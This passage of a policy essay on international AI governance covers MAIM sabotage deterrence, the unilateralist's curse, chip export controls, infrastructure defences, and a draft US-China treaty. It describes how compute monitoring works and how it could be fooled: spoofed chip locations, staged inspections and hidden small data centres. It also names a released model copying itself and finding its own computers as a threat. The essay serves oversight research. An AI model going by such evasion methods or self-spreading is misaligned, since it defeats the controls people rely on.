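A state that expects a rival to get past such controls may consider sabotage. In "Superintelligence Strategy", Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a system of deterrence based on sabotage, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Under MAIM, rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI before it succeeded.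 Because every state would know this, none would have much reason to try.

The argument rests on three premises.

- **Sole control of superintelligence would threaten every other state.** Its owner might invent weapons that make even a rival's nuclear arsenal useless, and no promise of good behaviour would reassure the others. If the owner lost control of it instead, they would be in danger too.
- **Other states would notice the project in time.** They already spy on one another's technology.
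- **They could stop it.** Frontier AI needs huge data centres that are hard to hide or bury, laboratories have weak security, and the supply of chips is easy to disrupt.

The threatened responses escalate from spying to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and, finally, threats that go beyond AI. A state would start with the mildest, to warn its rival and leave time to talk. Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to explain these steps to each other in advance, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary online service.

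The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side could destroy the other even after being hit first. Nuclear deterrence threatens revenge for an attack, while MAIM relies on sabotage that would stop a project before anyone could use it. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that sabotage would deter even if the victim never learned who was responsible.

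### Whether the threat would work

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states can monitor rivals' AI progress well enough to deter them. Spies and satellites can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm leaves no such physical evidence, and DeepSeek's cheap R1 model surprised officials in Washington in January 2025. A state might miss the decisive advance, or it might see a rival stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and wrongly conclude that the rival is trying to build superintelligence. Spying on a rival's progress also looks just like stealing its secrets, so monitoring itself causes alarm.

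Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if dangerous projects are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival has a 2% chance of starting one in any year, and that intelligence agencies detect 90% of real projects but also raise an alarm in 10% of years without one. The chance of a correct alarm in any year is 0.02 × 0.9 = 1.8%, and the chance of a false one is 0.98 × 0.1 = 9.8%. About 84% of alarms would be false, so a government that acted on every alarm would usually sabotage something harmless.

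Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their proposals for openness would reduce the problem. They are right about openness, but a threat of sabotage also gives states a reason to hide and scatter their projects. Iraq did this after Israel bombed and destroyed its Osirak reactor in 1981, expanding a secret nuclear programme that IAEA inspectors missed.

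Critics also complain that nobody knows what would trigger an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja name one red line, an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. They add that a threat can work without a precise red line. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be.

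However, companies are automating research gradually, whereas an attack on a power grid is sudden. If AI already accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, as METR guessed, a rival would have to decide whether that was close enough to full automation to justify an attack. David Abecassis of MIRI thinks the last stage could take only days or weeks, too little time to escalate step by step. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would take months or years under most forecasts, and that better monitoring would let states set an earlier threshold.

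Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, question whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A state that stops its project loses about as much as it would if a rival sabotaged it, so it may as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. One reply is that the state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and that refusing to talk would reveal its intentions. That may be true, but the threat would then slow a determined state rather than deter it.

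The most serious objection is that sabotage could start a war between nuclear powers. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the pursuit of total dominance is the real aggression and that an escalation ladder is safer than an improvised attack. They suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing a rival's AI. It is uncertain whether such a country would be right to fear its rival's AI that much. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear arsenal even from superintelligence. If so, a state that is losing the race could rely on its nuclear weapons and would have less need to attack. But Rendall and colleagues warn that leaders could be quick to attack in a crisis even if their fear was unfounded.

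MAIM's proposals for openness and for warning rivals in advance would be useful in almost any race. The threat of physical attack is much harder to justify, because governments would have to make their most dangerous decision with poor evidence and little time.

### The unilateralist's curse

The danger grows with the number of states that can act. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg consider a group in which any member can take a drastic step alone. Each member means well but has only an imperfect estimate of whether the step would do good. If even one member overestimates its value enough, the step happens, however many others hold back, so the outcome depends on whoever overestimates it most.

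Suppose any of five states could sabotage a project, and the true value of sabotage is −10 because the resulting conflict would do more harm than the project. Each state estimates this value with an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10, and acts if its estimate is above zero. To act, a state must overestimate the value by more than one standard deviation, which has a probability of 16%. The chance that at least one of the five acts is 1 − 0.84⁵, or about 58%. The table compares this rule with others and includes the case where the true value is +10.

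| Who decides | Chance of harmful sabotage | Chance of beneficial sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| One state is able to act | 16% | 84% |
| Any of five may act | 58% | Over 99% |
| Any of five may act, but only if its estimate is above 8 | 17% | 99% |
| Three of the five must agree | 3% | 97% |
| The five act on their average estimate | 1% | 99% |

The last three rows correspond roughly to the remedies that Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose. A state can correct for the curse on its own by asking why nobody else has acted and demanding stronger evidence than it otherwise would. It can defer to the group's judgement, for instance through a vote. Or the group can share its evidence and reasoning before anyone acts.

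States that fear domination will be reluctant to wait for a vote, and they rarely show a rival their best intelligence. Allies could still promise that none of them will act until another's intelligence service has independently reached the same conclusion. If at least two of the five had to agree, the chance of harmful sabotage would fall from 58% to 18%. All these figures assume independent errors. If allies rely on the same spy, they may all make the same mistake, so a second opinion would add little.

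Export controls are less prone to the unilateralist's curse, because a government can reverse them and needs foreign help to make them work. If the Dutch or Japanese government thinks an American restriction is a mistake, it can decline to join. Bills in the US Senate would compel such allies to match American limits on equipment for Chinese chipmakers. That would make the controls harder to evade but would also remove a check on American misjudgement.

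### Time or trust

Supporters of these measures say that lengthening the lead gives the leader more time. But the time helps only if the leader uses it for safety, and Washington gives a different purpose. The stated aim in the January 2026 rule is to maintain America's "technological superiority". Anthropic's argument for cutting off China's access to American computing power is political. It says democracies must lead in AI because authoritarian governments could use the best models to automate repression. The company also wants to slow down, though it competes with Chinese developers.

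The Chinese government says that Washington stretches the idea of national security and abuses export controls to hold back Chinese companies. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi announced in October 2023, opposes both exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI and unilateral coercive measures that disrupt the supply chain. Chinese officials have commercial reasons to take this position because they want the chips. But the American text about superiority is good evidence for their reading, and a government that holds this view will suspect that any later safety proposal has the same aim.

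Kyle Chan (2026) of Brookings told Congress that Chinese policymakers are trying to put AI to use rather than to reach AGI. If he is right, the controls slow a race to AGI that Beijing has not joined, and they might persuade it to join. But several Chinese companies are trying to reach AGI, and their government could adopt that goal too.

The record so far doesn't show that controls make agreement impossible. In September 2025 Washington extended its restrictions to companies owned by Chinese firms that were already restricted, and within two weeks China announced sweeping limits on rare earth exports. After Trump and Xi met at the end of October, both governments suspended these measures for a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) put the American suspension into effect. The two governments were still talking about AI in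 November 2026, days after Washington restricted chip rentals.

Washington can therefore bargain with export controls, but in 2025 it traded them for minerals, not for safety. The controls also weaken as China replaces American products. Chinese analysts quoted by Tao accept that the controls limit access to advanced computing, and expect them to speed up the shift to domestic chips. China was pursuing self-reliance before 2022, so the controls are not the only cause of that shift. But once China no longer needs Nvidia, Washington will have less to offer in a negotiation, and foreign inspectors will find it harder to count China's chips.

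On this evidence, limits on the most advanced chips are defensible if a government uses the time gained to work on safety and says what would make it lift them. Open-ended limits whose only stated goal is to stay ahead are harder to justify as protection against existential risk. Sabotage differs from chip controls because one discovered attack could end talks that have so far continued despite the controls.

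### Signs of which is happening

If the controls are delaying rivals, the gap should widen in the capability the leader fears, not just in the number of chips. The February deadline for rented chips gives a date from which to check this. The rule has worked if Chinese developers lose a large part of their foreign computing and their next models arrive later than expected. If the models arrive on schedule, smuggled chips, domestic chips or better methods have made up for the lost computing.

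The test also depends on what the leader does. The time gained is being used for safety if American companies wait longer before using new models, or if Congress limits how fast they may advance. If the lead grows and the companies release models just as quickly, the controls are helping them win a race rather than making it safer.

Angry statements from Beijing are weak evidence of lost trust, since it has issued them after most American rules. These would be more serious:

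- China cancels a session of the AI dialogue and gives chip controls as the reason.
- It answers a new restriction by withholding something unrelated to chips, such as incident warnings.
- Chinese scientists stop attending meetings with foreign colleagues.
- Beijing puts its leading laboratories under one secret national programme, or moves frontier computing to military sites.

The last of these would especially worry a government that relies on deterrence, because its rival would have become harder to monitor just when a false alarm could start a war. In that case, the government should lower the threat and offer to exchange information before it considers escalating further.

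## Preparing defences and keeping a later agreement possible

A government that can neither persuade its rivals to slow down nor slow them itself still controls its own hospitals, power grids and laws. It can prepare these for attacks by AI that it doesn't control. It can also help keep limits on AI technically possible in case other governments come to want them. It can start on both alone, and both are useful whether or not cooperation returns.

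### Repairing software faster

The WannaCry attack of May 2017 shows how much harm a known flaw can do. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) describes how the program, which locked files and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. British hospitals cancelled procedures, and some shut down their computers as a precaution because central advice came too late. The attack cost the National Health Service £92 million. It stopped spreading when an independent researcher registered a web address that the program checked before infecting more machines.

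AI makes it more dangerous to install repairs slowly, because a published repair shows attackers where the flaw was and AI can help them exploit it sooner. Suppose the number of exposed computers halves every 20 days as organisations install a repair. If attackers need 40 days to build a working attack, a quarter of the computers are still exposed when they strike. If AI cuts that time to five days, 84% are still exposed. To get back to a quarter, organisations would have to halve the number every two and a half days.

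A government can set deadlines for hospitals and power companies to fix software flaws, and pay people to maintain the free software these organisations rely on. It can also arrange for defenders to use the strongest AI models before attackers do. Rushed fixes can cause outages, so operators of large networks should test even urgent ones on a few machines first. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers.

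Britain also benefited from having a trusted technical body. Its National Cyber Security Centre was less than a year old when WannaCry struck, but it had enough expertise to coordinate the response. The government later centralised its handling of cyber emergencies.

### Epidemics and essential services

In 2022, British health officials found poliovirus in London's sewage before anyone in the city was paralysed, and offered children an extra vaccine dose. This is good evidence that sewage surveillance works, but the laboratories were testing specifically for polio. To detect an engineered virus that nobody expects, they would have to sequence all the genetic material in a sample, which is more expensive.

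Screening DNA orders is a weaker defence. Many companies that make DNA to order check whether a customer is asking for part of a dangerous organism, but when researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested 38 suppliers with disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, 36 sent the material. A government can make better screening a condition of selling DNA in its territory, though an attacker may still order from a country that doesn't require it.

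Emergency plans are worth little until people have used them. A 2019 global index of epidemic preparedness ranked the United States first and Britain second, and both then lost more people to COVID-19 than most rich countries did. South Korea, which had changed its laws after a 2015 outbreak of another coronavirus, quickly authorised tests and recorded about 900 deaths in 2020.

Essential services also need a way to work without their computers. In 2017 a Russian cyberattack destroyed most of the shipping company Maersk's network. Staff rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. The chairman said they handled about 80% of the usual cargo by hand in the meantime. They could restore the network only because a power cut in Ghana had kept one copy of a crucial database offline. A hospital or payments system should deliberately keep an offline copy and practise restoring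 from it.

### What these defences do not reach

These measures would help against ordinary criminals and natural epidemics too, but they would not be enough against the worst dangers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that some attacks, possibly including those with biological weapons, may always be cheaper than the defence against them. Even where defenders can win in the end, AI may be able to attack power stations before anyone has finished securing them. A superintelligence might also invent weapons that no one has prepared for.

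A government also cannot count on switching off a capable AI that has spread to other countries. Barnett cites a RAND report on extreme responses, such as shutting down the global internet or destroying electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses. Even these might fail, since some data centres are shielded. Domestic defences also do nothing to stop a foreign company or government from gaining lasting dominance through AI. Preventing these dangers requires stopping the dangerous system from being built.

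### How governments could lose the ability to stop

If governments later decide to restrain AI development, it may be too late. Barnett, who works at MIRI, considers a plan that would limit the compute anyone may use for training and monitor all large clusters of AI chips. Barnett lists 15 ways this plan could become much harder or impossible to carry out, and sorts them into four groups.

| Group | What could happen | Can governments reverse it? |
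|---|---|---|
| Hardware | They lose track of existing chips or new production, or owners learn to fool the monitoring | The first two with difficulty; they can repair the monitoring |
| Limits on training | Algorithms improve, a new kind of AI needs less compute, developers train across many small sites, or bans on research fail | Almost impossible for better algorithms and new kinds of AI; difficult for the rest |
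| Dangerous models | Someone trains one, releases it, or lets loose one that can copy itself and find its own computers | Almost impossible |
| Politics | Society comes to depend on AI, companies gain influence, states refuse inspection or won't punish violations, or the balance of power changes | Difficult for dependence and the balance of power; possible for the rest |

Better algorithms are hard to reverse because nobody can make researchers forget them. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. If training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today, 16 of the same chips could train it in the same time after about eight years at the slow rate, or about two years at the fast rate.

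Training a model is easier to restrict than using it, because a finished model can run on so few chips that governments would have to monitor every small cluster. A model that can do AI research is especially hard to contain, since it could find better algorithms without another large training run.

Nobody knows where the point of no return is, so Barnett recommends acting early. That argument would apply just as well in any year, and it can't by itself justify an expensive measure. But the steps proposed for now are fairly cheap:

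- **Find the chips.** Governments would look for existing stockpiles and require new chips to prove where they are. Small users would rent computing power instead of buying chips.
- **Keep production concentrated.** Chip-making machines would go only to countries that would probably accept inspections later.
- **Pay for monitoring technology**, through government laboratories, grants or rules for chip makers.
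- **Track what AI can do.** Developers would have to report capabilities, incidents and chip stocks, and the law would protect whistle-blowers.
- **Talk to rivals**, for example by exchanging the locations of large data centres.

Any government can fund research or protect whistle-blowers. Keeping chip production concentrated is more contentious, since many states want their own industry. Renting chips instead of buying them would also give a few cloud companies more power. A government worried about that could start with the other measures.

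### Finding the chips

Any agreement would need verification. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into checking that declared uses of chips follow the rules, that known data centres have no undeclared uses, and that there are no hidden data centres.

A chip can help prove its location. A trusted server sends it a message, and the chip replies with a digital signature that only it can produce. Signals travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond through optical fibre, so if the message and reply together take no more than five milliseconds, the chip is probably within 500 kilometres of the server. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) puts the cost at less than $1 million for the chips' software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Nvidia is developing such a system.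 In March 2026, a committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously approved a bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips.

The method can't track a chip that is still in a crate, and owners can try to distort its results with detours or unusually fast connections. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

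Inspectors can also visit and compare serial numbers with export records. American prosecutors allege that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro shipped the real servers to China and showed inspectors non-working copies with the right labels. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the visit. Inspectors should therefore check that the machines work and that the people they meet are who they claim to be.

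Inspectors could avoid travelling by asking an owner to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby American embassy within a day or two. If the owner has secretly moved 5% of its chips to another country and inspectors ask for 60, the chance that at least one of those is missing is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%.

None of this finds an undeclared data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a site must be to look like any other building.

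| Equivalent number of H100 chips | What the site looks like | Chance of finding it from space |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Uses about 10 megawatts and has a large water-cooling plant | Good, unless someone hides it |
| 1,000 | Has air-cooling units like those of a hospital or hotel | Poor |
| 100 | Fits into a 12-metre container | Almost none |

The threshold of 10,000 comes from a single public study. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites, but a determined state might hide larger ones. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that much of the rest is traceable too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. New chips are easier to track because few factories make them. If an agreement tracked all new production, inspectors would only have to search for the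 old chips.

### Telling training from use

During training, thousands of chips constantly exchange corrections to the model, whereas chips that only answer questions send out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart therefore like the idea of limiting the connections between groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips exchange data quickly with one another but have only a very slow link to the outside.

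A rough calculation shows why this could work. A group of chips that writes a million tokens a second, at four bytes each, needs a link that carries four megabytes a second. The corrections for a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, come to two million megabytes. Sending them once over that link would take almost six days, and ordinary training sends them many thousands of times. But developers are learning to exchange corrections less often and to compress them. If they cut the data a thousandfold, the transfer would take about eight minutes.

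The operator could also log everything its chips do, and inspectors could rerun randomly chosen entries on computers that both sides trust. If one entry in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false entry. The logged work must also account for all the time the chips were running, which power meters can help confirm.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would make such logs harder to fake. It sits on the cables between a data centre and the outside world and computes a short digital fingerprint of everything that passes. Inspectors receive only the fingerprints, so they learn no secrets. Later they can demand the data behind any fingerprint and have a secure facility check that it matches the declared work. The operator can see exactly what the inspectors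 receive, and neither side has to trust the other's processor. But nobody has built the device, and someone would still have to make sure that no other cable connects the data centre to the outside world.

Limits on research are harder to check than limits on training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers software that would scan everything people ask AI models to do, looking for forbidden research. Users could evade the scanning by disguising their requests or running a model on a few unmonitored chips. The software would also be a powerful tool for watching dissidents.

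Whistle-blowers, interviews and spies could cover some of these gaps. A secret project needs skilled people, and any of them might talk. By the estimate in the draft US-China agreement, only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI, so a government would find it hard to recruit many of them unnoticed. But loyal or frightened staff are less likely to talk, and detection will become harder as AI does more of the research and projects need fewer people.

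### What is ready and what is not

| Method | State in 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | Ready | Staged equipment, and owners who refuse entry |
| Whistle-blower programmes and interviews | Ready | Staff who are loyal or afraid |
| Satellites and spies | In use | Small or well-hidden sites |
| Location by signal delay | Possible within about a year | Stolen keys, and chips in storage |
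| Slow links between groups of chips | Possible with small changes to existing equipment | New ways of training across many sites |
| Repeating declared work | Pilot projects | Few computers that rivals would both trust |
| Tamper-proof monitoring inside chips | Research | Attacks by well-funded states |
| Proof that nobody has kept a copy of a model | Unsolved | Copies are easy to make and hide |

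The pilots are small. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes one on a single rack of Nvidia chips. It also describes a test site where another company, Lucid Computing, lets a government-funded team try to defeat its methods and publish the results, including failures. Both companies would benefit if governments spent more on verification, so the published failures are especially useful.

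Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical methods until there is much more progress. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about a quick start, because inspectors' access can make up for missing technology. Inspectors who can't tell what a chip is doing can at least watch its owner switch it off, though the owner then can't use it at all.

A single state can speed this up by fitting monitoring devices to its own data centres and inviting foreign experts to try to break them. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1988, when their scientists measured explosions at each other's nuclear test sites. In 1990, with new verification rules, their 1974 treaty limiting underground tests came into force.

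### The draft US-China agreement

MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025 is the fullest example of an agreement these checks could support. Led by the United States and China, it would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people kept using existing AI. MIRI's *Summary* sets out the treaty's limits on training, measured in FLOP, the total number of basic arithmetic operations.

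| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Only with approval and monitoring |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Owning the equivalent of more than 16 H100 chips | Only in a monitored facility |

These limits are strict. DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025 used about four times as much compute as the ban would allow. The limit on chips supports the limit on training, because an H100 working at half its top speed performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 16 of them would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

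A hidden site with 10,000 such chips could do it in a little over two days, and one with 1,000 in about three weeks. Satellites might miss the larger site if it were concealed, and would probably miss the smaller one even without special concealment. The agreement would therefore depend heavily on tracking chips from the factory onward and on people willing to report violations.

An executive council, at first just the United States and China, would run the agreement by unanimous decision. A technical body would monitor facilities, and inspectors from both countries would have to approve each medium-sized training run. Any member could request an inspection at short notice, but the council would have to approve it unanimously, so either country could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. A refusal would at least be a warning to the other country, which would also continue its own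 spying.

The provisions for outsiders matter because other countries would eventually catch up. The designers guess that a US-China halt without wider enforcement would last only a couple of years before another developer reached the frontier. Countries that joined would get security benefits and access to AI for permitted uses, while members would control exports of chips and chip-making equipment to those that stayed out. If an outsider seemed to be building superintelligence, members could freeze its assets, restrict its trade or, in an emergency, attack the facility. They would have to explain their actions publicly, limit the damage and stop once the project ended. These conditions are sensible, but attacking a nuclear power would still be dangerous.

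A member could leave the agreement after giving 12 months' notice, and the others could use that time to try to keep it from retaining the means to build superintelligence. The United States would also give up its lead, and governments would have to restrict research that is now legal. The agreement's designers accept that the political will for this doesn't exist. They suggest smaller steps first, such as a joint promise not to use AI to attack essential infrastructure, advance notice of large training runs, and shared tests of verification methods.

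### Preparing for agreement after a crisis

In their Chatham House study of the deadlock, Wilkinson and colleagues think that a crisis may create the political will. A crisis makes inaction more damaging, weakens those who would normally block a decision, and gives a few officials or experts unusual authority. The opportunity soon passes, so governments use whatever is already available. The study recommends preparing three things before a crisis.

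1. **Treaty texts.** Governments agree on the scope and main duties while the pressure is low, and divide the text into parts that they can combine to suit the crisis. American officials had drafted limits on certain refrigerant gases years before other countries were ready to adopt them in 2016.
2. **Triggers.** States decide which events would start a response. Evidence that someone had used AI to design a biological weapon might require immediate reports to other governments. At home, a trigger could allow officials to demand data or restrict an AI system temporarily, under the supervision of the courts.
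3. **Institutes with crisis powers.** AI safety and security institutes get a formal role in emergencies, enough money, and teams that can work across borders.

The Chernobyl accident of April 1986 supports the argument for preparing texts in advance. By September, states had adopted conventions on early warning and emergency assistance, based on guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency had already written. But these conventions covered the easiest kinds of cooperation. A general convention on the safety of nuclear power plants followed only in 1994, and it contains no penalties.

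The 2008 financial crisis led to stricter rules. The leaders of the G20 met two months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, and within about two years governments had created the Financial Stability Board and agreed on higher capital requirements for banks. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute this to harm that hit all the major economies, causes that experts understood, and institutions that already existed. Poorer countries had little influence on the rules. The banks also needed government money to survive, which gave governments leverage that they might lack over AI companies.

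COVID-19 did far more harm but brought much weaker cooperation. Governments argued over where the virus came from, blamed one another and competed for vaccines. An AI crisis could easily divide them too. If a failure froze payments in New York and Shanghai on the same day, both governments would have reason to act together, but if an American AI agent caused a blackout in Shanghai, Beijing might suspect an attack and speed up its own AI programme. The shock of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957 sped up the American missile programme in the same way.

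The break-in at Hugging Face was a mild test. In the following months, companies paused some work and let evaluators in, and the US and China agreed to open an incident channel, but no government limited training. This response was more like the quick but modest one to Chernobyl than like the banking reforms.

But the first real crisis may be an existential catastrophe, which would leave nobody able to write better rules. A smaller crisis could also come too late, after dangerous models had already spread. The plan needs the first disaster to change minds while leaving governments in charge, and nobody can arrange that.

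Wilkinson and colleagues call preparing for a crisis second-best, but it is still worth doing, because the resources needed for a draft text or a trained response team are small compared with the harm either might limit. It would be reckless to postpone other measures in the hope that a crisis will make them easier.

A government can test its preparations with a one-day exercise in which a foreign AI model has shut down part of the country's power grid. Officials would find out whether their institute can legally order a company to stop a model, and whether anyone has kept the records needed to show what happened. They would also have to reach someone in the rival government who can act.
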